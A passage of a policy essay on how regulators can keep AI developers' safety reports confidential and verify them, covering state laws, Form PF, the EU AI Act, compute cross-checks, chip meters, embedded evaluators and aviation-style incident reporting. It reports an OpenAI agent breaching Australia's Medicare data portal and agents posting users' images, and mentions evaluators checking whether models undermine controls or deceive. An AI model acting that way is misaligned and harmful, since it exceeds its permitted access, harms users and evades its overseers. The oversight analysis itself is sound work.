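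New York's rules on sharing are looser in that its office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" and may choose whether to consider the risks to trade secrets. They are stricter in that, under the text published by the New York State Senate, a report stays exempt from the state's public-records law after the office shares it. New York can enforce this rule against its own agencies but cannot impose it on the federal government or another state.

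New York's exemption also contains an imprecise cross-reference. It covers reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as covering the summaries, but the legislature could easily remove the doubt.

In both states, developers may redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. They must describe what they removed, as far as secrecy allows. They must also keep the full version for five years, so it still exists if a court or investigator later has grounds to demand it.

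### Form PF, a working model

Hedge funds and other private funds file confidential reports on Form PF with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Congress authorised the reports in 2010, after the financial crisis. The U.S. Code's *Reports by investment advisers* requires them to include information such as a fund's borrowing, its trading positions and how much it could lose if a trading partner failed. This information would be very valuable to competitors, as would a developer's compute records.

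The statute answers most of a company's questions about who can obtain its report:

- The SEC shares reports with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal and state regulators that looks for threats to the financial system.
- Nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to get them.
- Congress can see them if it agrees to keep them confidential.
- Other federal agencies and the industry's self-regulatory bodies can request them for purposes within their own jurisdiction, and must then protect them as the SEC does.
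- A federal court can order the SEC to produce them in a case brought by the government or the SEC.

Unlike a statistical agency working under CIPSEA, the SEC can act on what it learns about a named fund. The public gets quarterly totals instead of the reports. The SEC anonymises and adds up the figures, rounding or masking some of them, as it explains in *Private Funds Statistics*. These totals go back to 2013 but are slow to appear. The edition for the first quarter of 2025 included filings received as late as November 13 that year, more than seven months after the quarter ended. SEC staff also use the data to test claims about private funds when they write rules, according to the SEC's 2025 report to Congress.

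The statute protects the SEC from being forced to disclose a report, but the SEC's stated intention not to publish identifiable data is only a policy. Separate limits in securities law apply to proprietary information, such as trading strategies.

Form PF's filing requirements have changed more than its promise of confidentiality. Advisers now have to file if they manage at least $150 million in private funds. Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026) describes a proposal to raise this threshold to $1 billion, which would exempt about half of current filers but still cover over 90% of private funds' assets. Regulators adopted an expanded version of the form in 2024 but have repeatedly delayed the compliance deadline, most recently to July 1, 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *SEC and CFTC Further Extend Compliance Date* (2026).

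An AI regulator could copy the confidentiality terms almost word for word, but a size threshold would be riskier. Exempting the two smallest developers in the invented industry would lose only 5% of the hours of use, but one of them is E, the only developer whose compute does not match its reported use. With only five developers, the regulator also could not publish totals as detailed as the SEC's, which cover thousands of funds.

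### The AI Act's confidentiality rule

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. The article applies both to what the AI Office learns from developers of general-purpose models and to national regulators' records. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary to assess risks and use their powers. They must delete the data once they no longer need them, and take "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" (quoted in Duddu et al.).

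The article still lets authorities exchange information and issue public warnings. They can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection. A separate EU law gives the public access to documents held by EU institutions, but the Commission can withhold documents to protect a company's commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A European journalist can therefore argue that the public needs to know about a dangerous model. Exemption 4 in American law does not provide for that argument.

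Article 78 sets no penalty for a leak, but EU officials have a duty of secrecy under the treaties, and the EU must compensate people for unlawful damage that its institutions cause. In 1985 the EU's top court ordered the Commission to compensate Stanley Adams, who had told it about the drug company Roche's illegal sales practices. The Commission's handling of his documents had helped Roche identify him, and Swiss police had arrested him. The court held Adams partly responsible and awarded him half of his losses.

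### When coded records are still personal data

Article 78 protects companies' secrets, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. A company can replace names with codes and keep the list that matches codes to names, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. If a bank pseudonymises its customers' names in its AI logs and sends the logs to a regulator, the bank is still handling personal data because it can still identify the customers. Until 2025 it was less clear whether the regulator would also be handling personal data.

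The EU's top court addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had asked the shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the list of names. Some commenters complained that the board had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

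The court held that a person's opinions are information about that person, but that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. The data may be anonymous in the hands of a recipient that has no means it could reasonably be expected to use to identify the people. The board still had to tell the commenters who would receive their comments, because it could identify them when it collected the comments.

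A regulator might not benefit much from this ruling. In 2016 the same court held that an IP address could be personal data for a website operator that had legal means of getting the user's name from the internet provider. An AI regulator that can order the bank to reveal its customer list is in a similar position. A research body without that power would have a better claim that the logs were anonymous, provided the conversations themselves did not identify anyone. Either way, the bank should tell its customers in advance who will receive the logs.

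Truly anonymous data fall outside the GDPR. In 2014 the EU's national privacy regulators set out three risks to check when judging whether data are anonymous: whether someone could single out a person, link two records about the same person, or infer something new about them. A published summary that let a reader work out someone's illness, as in the *CLIOPATRA* attack, could fail the inference check even if it named nobody. The regulators' successor, the European Data Protection Board, issued draft guidelines on anonymisation in 2026. The Commission has also proposed adding to the GDPR the idea that data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

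This table compares the confidentiality terms for records about an identifiable company:

| Law | Who else can get the records | What officials may use them for | Penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Anyone, if the president decides that national defence requires it | Administering and enforcing the Act | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison |
| California, SB 53 | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies | No stated limit | None in the law itself |
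| New York, RAISE Act | Other governmental entities | No stated limit | None in the law itself |
| Form PF | Congress, other agencies and some courts, with conditions | Protecting investors and the public, and assessing systemic risk | Up to a year in prison under the Trade Secrets Act |
| EU AI Act | Other EU authorities, and foreign regulators under an agreement | Assessing risk and using powers under the Act | Depends on national law and EU staff rules |

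Penalties deter leaks but cannot undo them. In 2024 a court sentenced Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US Internal Revenue Service, to five years in prison for leaking the tax records of President Trump and thousands of other wealthy people to reporters. By then, news organisations had published stories based on the records.

### Executive Order 14243

In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, which directs federal agencies to share unclassified data with one another. Agencies had 30 days to rescind or change any guidance that hindered this sharing. They also had to give officials chosen by the president or the agency's head full access to unclassified records to find waste, fraud and abuse. OpenMined's *Eliminating Silos Without Sacrificing Privacy* argues that agencies could share data responsibly by analysing it where it is already held. The order does not require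 this approach and encourages agencies to consolidate their records.

The order applies only as far as the law allows, so disputes over data sharing have depended on the wording of particular statutes. The Department of Agriculture cited the order in 2025 when it asked states for the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of people who receive food stamps. More than 20 states sued. That October a federal judge stopped the department from withholding money from those states for refusing, because the demand probably violated the food-stamp law's limits on sharing.

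A policy gave much weaker protection to people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for low-income people. The government had long promised not to use their data for immigration enforcement, but in 2025 health officials began sharing it with the Department of Homeland Security. A judge blocked the sharing in August, largely because the government had not properly explained its change of policy. The agencies then explained it, and in December he let them share basic details, such as addresses, that another statute allowed immigration officials to obtain.

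A strong statute does not always prevent a disclosure in time. In April 2025, the tax service agreed to help immigration officials find people. A judge refused to block the agreement in May, finding that the tax-secrecy law permitted it, and in August the tax service gave immigration officials about 47,000 taxpayers' addresses. In November, three months after that disclosure, another judge halted the sharing because the tax service had probably broken that law in how it carried out the agreement.

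Loosely worded exceptions also weaken statutes. The Privacy Act lets an agency's employees see personal records they need for their work. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed members of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, to use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. California's "specific need to know" rule for internal-use summaries could lead to similar disputes over who needs to see them.

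These disputes all concerned records about individuals, and companies may have more money and stronger claims with which to defend their own records. But if a federal agency collected AI data under a policy that limited their use to safety research, a later administration could change the policy and let tax inspectors, immigration officials or the military use the data, as far as existing statutes allowed.

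### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Courts can also override promises that companies make to their users. The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and want evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces their work. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep new conversations lasted until late September. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or those with zero data retention agreements.

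In November 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million consumer conversations. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant ones. The publishers wanted the full sample so they could also test OpenAI's defence. The judge found that users had enough protection because the sample was a small part of OpenAI's records, OpenAI would first remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see the conversations. A higher judge upheld the decision in January 2026.

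None of the users were parties to the case, and no confidentiality law for AI reports would have changed the result, because the publishers requested the records from OpenAI, not from a regulator. But if a regulator held a copy of the conversations, litigants could also request them from the regulator. A public-records exemption, like those in California and New York, does not by itself stop a court from ordering disclosure to a litigant.

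The Form PF statute gives stronger protection because, under it, nobody can compel the SEC to disclose a report, with a few exceptions that don't include private lawsuits. The Supreme Court enforced similar language in 1982, when it refused to let two local governments see confidential address lists from the 1980 census. The governments wanted the lists to show that the Census Bureau had undercounted their residents. The justices held that the census law barred disclosure both through the Freedom of Information Act and in a lawsuit.

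### Demands from legislatures

Legislators can often get information that reporters and litigants cannot. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas to agencies and companies. California's law explicitly allows, but does not require, officials to send incident reports to the legislature. It has no similar provision for the summaries of internal use.

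A legislature that receives confidential records may decide to publish them. Federal tax law gives certain congressional committees access to individual tax returns. After a long court fight, the House Ways and Means Committee obtained six years of Donald Trump's returns in November 2022 and voted the next month to release them. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debates and committee proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its public record.

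The Form PF law requires Congress to agree to confidentiality before it sees a report. This requirement may discourage careless disclosure, but it could be hard to enforce against a member who reads a report aloud. A regulator could lower the risk by giving legislators totals first and letting them inspect individual reports in a secure room. It should not withhold the reports entirely, because legislators need a way to find out whether the regulator is ignoring serious incidents.

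### Which promises are hardest to undo

A company policy or an agency's guidance is the easiest promise to change. The officials who wrote it can withdraw it, and a court may require only a better explanation. A regulation takes longer to change and usually requires public notice and comment. Only Congress can repeal a limit in a federal statute, and until then a company or a state may be able to ask a court to enforce it. Under *Monsanto*, an explicit guarantee in a statute can also make it expensive for the government to disclose secrets that companies have already submitted.

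In 1961, the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission obtain a paper company's own copies of its Census Bureau reports. The Bureau had told companies that their reports were confidential, but the Court held that the statute protected only the Bureau's copies. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the following year.

Statutes can also fail to keep data confidential. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry living in the Washington area. The protection returned in 1947. A clause like the one in the Defense Production Act leaves the decision to disclose with the president, so in practice it is little stronger than a presidential policy.

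The most durable protection is not to keep the record. During the copyright case, zero data retention protected business customers because OpenAI had no conversations of theirs to preserve. A statute for AI reports could combine that approach with Article 78's duties to request only necessary data and delete them afterwards, and with Form PF's short list of recipients, each of which must protect the data as the regulator does. It should also state which uses are forbidden, make leaking a crime, and allow developers to sue before an unlawful transfer takes place. S. 4476 would exempt companies' submissions from the Freedom of Information Act, but a developer handing over its compute records would also need these protections.

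## Whether a regulator can check what it is told

A confidentiality law protects false records as well as true ones, so a regulator also needs ways to check what companies send it. For example, it can compare two records that should agree. In the invented industry of five developers, the other four use 2 units of compute per million hours of use. At that ratio, developer E's 12 units would support 6 million hours, but E reports only 1 million. It may have left 5 million hours out of its report.

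E's lack of incidents is inconclusive. At the industry's average rate, a developer would expect 0.9 incidents in 6 million hours and would have none about 40% of the time.

Leaving out hours makes a developer's incident rate look worse, so E would need another motive, such as hiding a new product or staying below a size threshold. A developer that wanted to look safer would exaggerate its hours. If C claimed 30 million hours instead of 10 million, its rate would fall from 0.30 incidents per million hours to 0.10, the same as A's. But its 20 units of compute would then be only 0.67 per million hours, a third of what A, B and D use, and the regulator could ask why.

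### Innocent explanations

E may be telling the truth. Several honest explanations would fit its figures, and the regulator could test each against a different record:

| Why E might use more compute | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| It is training a new model | Network traffic and power use in the data center |
| Its agents reason for longer before they act | Token counts in customers' bills |
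| It also serves customers in other industries | Customer accounts |
| It rents spare chips for busy periods | Chip activity over the day |
| Its chips are older and do less work per hour | The cloud provider's equipment list |

Suppose the cloud provider's records show that E used 5 units to train a new model and left 1 unit idle. The other 6 units served customers in this industry. If E's agents process three times as many tokens per hour as the other developers' agents, with the same compute per token, those 6 units support 1 million hours and E's report is correct. If E's agents process tokens at the same rate as the others, the 6 units support 3 million hours, and E's report omits 2 million.

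Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already count reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working out an answer, separately from the tokens in the answer. They also record when a model reduces the compute behind a request by reusing stored results instead of repeating a calculation.

Real developers' ratios would vary much more than those of A to D. If honest developers used anywhere from 2 to 6 units per million hours, an efficient developer could hide two-thirds of its use and still look normal. The check therefore finds large omissions better than small ones, and it improves as the regulator learns what kind of model each developer runs.

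### Cloud providers as witnesses

A cross-check proves little if both figures come from the same source. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed that companies that rent out chips keep records of large customers' computing and use them to verify what those customers tell the government. It compared this to banks' duties to identify their customers and keep records that help investigators trace illicit money.

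Heim and colleagues concluded that billing information and basic technical data would probably be enough to estimate how much compute a customer had used and whether the customer was training a model or running one. The provider could make these estimates without reading the customer's code or data, but it would have to read them to confirm what data went into a model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. The researchers also listed evasion as an unsolved problem, since a customer might disguise one kind of work as another.

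A regulator should ask every large provider for a list of its big customers instead of asking one provider to confirm E's figure. If E rented 12 units from one provider and 10 from another but reported only the 12, the first provider could truthfully confirm that figure and the regulator would not learn about the other 10. The Stored Communications Act may stop providers from volunteering records about named customers, so a law would probably have to require the lists.

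Cloud providers are not always neutral, either. Microsoft has a partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have partnerships with Anthropic. A provider that contradicted a developer could lose a very large customer. Some developers own their data centers, so no outside company bills them for computing. Heim and colleagues wanted the same rules to cover computing that a company supplies to itself, but the regulator would then be relying on the developer to confirm its own claims. The electricity utility would be a better source, although it could confirm only how much power the site drew.

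### Records signed by chips

Chips could provide evidence of how much computation they perform, even in a developer's own data center. A chip would count its operations on a meter that can only go up, then sign the total with a secret key built into the hardware. The regulator could check the signature and add up the totals without seeing the developer's code.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several such designs, based on an August 2024 workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers. Besides how much computing they do, chips might report their location or which other chips they are connected to. The connections matter because training a large model requires many chips that exchange data very quickly.

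O'Gara and colleagues judged that effective use of these mechanisms needed more research. Chips would have to resist physical tampering by skilled attackers, possibly including governments, and the reports would have to avoid leaking trade secrets. The designs would also have to work across different chips and networks at a reasonable cost. Hardware changes take a long time to reach the market, so a regulator that wanted signed records in 2030 would have to start well before then. Some of the parts are already on sale, such as the secure enclaves in Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. However, the cheap attack on Intel's signing keys in 2025 shows why tamper resistance is the first problem listed.

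Even perfect meters would cover only the chips the regulator knew about. E could report the signed totals from 10,000 chips and say nothing about another 2,000. To catch this, the regulator would need sales records from the chipmaker and some way to track chips E resold or moved.

### Which checks are ready for running models

Ansari's taxonomy, from September 2026, rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models that are already in use:

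| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Token counts for each request, customer identity, the region that served a request, an off-switch |
| Near-term (two to three years) | 2 | Proof that a model ran inside a secure enclave, logs of which parts of a model were active |
| Requires research (five to ten years) | 2 | Zero-knowledge proof of each answer, a hardware certificate for each answer |
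| Speculative | 1 | Energy use for each request |

Fifteen methods are rated "deployable", which means only that a major provider already sells the underlying technology. Seven of them are controls, such as limits on how many requests a customer can make, and do not test a developer's report. Four others are classed as verification, but most of these still depend on the developer's honesty. For instance, a developer can report a safety test and its result, but nobody outside the company confirms the report. The methods that would let a regulator confirm a calculation for itself (enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and hardware certificates) are all in the lower categories.

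Ansari also considered who might try to defeat each method. The ratings hold if the company running the model cooperates, but none of the 20 methods was adequate against a company backed by a government's resources. This is a serious limitation when the company running the model is under suspicion. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second expert who independently rated seven of the methods agreed with Ansari on five and was more cautious about the other two.

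For the next few years, a regulator that doubts E's hours would learn more by having someone check E's token counts against its bills and its cloud provider's records than by waiting for cryptographic proof.

### Assessors inside the companies

An inspector with access to E's offices could check the hours by picking customers' invoices at random and seeing whether E's reported total included the use billed on each one. If E had left out 5% of its customers, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 92% of the time. To catch exaggeration, the inspector would pick entries from the reported total and ask for the invoices behind them.

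Outside evaluators, who used to test finished models shortly before release, have recently begun to work inside AI companies, though mostly to study how models behave. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model its staff use.

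In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff "employee-like access". Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and the design of its models. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

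METR's first large study under high access came out three weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

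Readers cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, a much broader right than the one it had announced in October, which covered only narrow categories. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

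The redactions grew as METR saw more. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it found the company's redactions to the public version justified on balance. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026, the reviewers saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. A regulator could resolve much of this conflict by receiving the unredacted report in confidence, because rivals would not see it.

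Access to internal data has already led METR to disagree with Anthropic on a point that people without that access would have missed. METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

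OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Their access covers agreed subjects and is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo may explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

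NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to accept them. The pilot is an improvement on the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

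Both programs are weaker than bank examination. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR and the other assessors depend on agreements with the companies they assess, and none of their published assignments is to audit hours of use or incident counts. A government could add that task cheaply because the assessors already work on site, but it would need a law that lets them see the billing records and report to the regulator without the company's approval.

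### Late and missing incident reports

AI usage produces bills and electricity readings, but an incident may leave no record that anyone recognises. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

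A delay of that length can have several causes. The developer's monitoring may miss the event, or an engineer may see it in a log and mistake it for a failed test. Lawyers may then decide that it falls outside the legal definition of an incident, and staff may not know which office in a foreign country to tell. The organisation that suffered the breach may notice strange traffic without realising that an AI agent caused it. Developers have missed such events. TechCrunch reported in September that OpenAI agents had posted 53 users' images on the internet without the company's knowledge.

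Short deadlines would not fix the earliest of these delays, because in California and New York the reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. A developer that discovered a June incident in September could still report on time. A minor breach of a data portal would probably not meet either state's definition of an incident. A regulator could at least require each report to state when the event happened, when the company discovered it and when it decided the event was reportable. A long delay before discovery would suggest weak monitoring, and a long delay between discovery and that decision would suggest reluctance to report.

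The regulator can estimate how many incidents never reach it by comparing two sources. Suppose the five developers report 15 incidents, customers separately report 10, and six appear on both lists. The developers have reported six of the 10 incidents that customers reported, or 60%. If they report the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 25. Epidemiologists use this method to count people whom hospital and police records miss. It tends to underestimate the total when the most serious cases are likely to appear on both lists, as they would be here.

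### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

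The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. The system has since received more than two million, and now gets roughly 100,000 a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

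For example, a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude sends NASA a written account. Analysts read it and may telephone the pilot with questions. They then date-stamp the part of the form with the pilot's name and return it, keeping no copy. NASA removes details that could identify the crew or airline before adding the report to a public database. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can correct it.

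The returned slip is valuable to the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the pilot reported within ten days of the event, or of learning about it;
- the violation was not deliberate and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

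The FAA also cannot use the report itself as evidence unless it concerns an accident or a crime, in which case NASA passes it on with the names attached.

It is harder to show that the system has made flying safer. Fatal airline crashes have become much rarer in the United States since 1976, but over the same decades airlines also installed alarms that warn of approaching ground and other aircraft, and improved their training. Nobody has been able to separate the effect of the reports from the effects of these changes. NASA warns that the number of reports cannot show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary. There is good evidence that the reports uncover specific hazards that somebody then corrects, but it does not show how many lives this has saved.

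### Immunity for pilots and for companies

Several features that make the reporting system work for pilots are missing among frontier developers. A description of an altitude mistake could fit thousands of flights, but a report about an escaped research agent could be narrowed to perhaps five developers even with the name removed. Pilots also value the promise of leniency because they know radar may have recorded their mistake. A developer has much less to gain from leniency if its own logs hold the only evidence.

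The larger difference is that a company can factor immunity into its plans. A pilot can seldom profit from a careless habit and could die in an accident it causes. A developer might save money by releasing an agent early, then report each failure promptly to avoid a fine. The five-year condition would also suit a company badly. If C had three incidents in a year, it could lose its protection after the first and have a reason to hide the other two.

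The FAA has a separate program for airlines that report their own violations, but it can accept a report without making the airline fix the problem promptly. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the aircraft keep carrying passengers for days before Southwest inspected them. Several had cracks. After two FAA inspectors complained to Congress, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

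NASA's model would suit the people who work with AI much better than it would suit the companies, because a neutral body could remove a person's name from a report even where it could not disguise the company. Developers and their customers employ many thousands of engineers, nurses and bank staff who may see an agent misbehave. Their reports would also give the regulator a second list of incidents to compare with the developers' own. California's portal already takes confidential reports from the public, but the office that runs it also passes information to the authorities that can punish a developer.

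Companies should get less than full immunity for reporting their own incidents. A regulator could reduce the fine for a developer that reported an incident before anyone else did, and raise it for one that hid an incident recorded in its logs. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a similar reduction for errors corrected in good faith. The Southwest case suggests that the regulator should reduce the fine only after an inspector has confirmed the repair.
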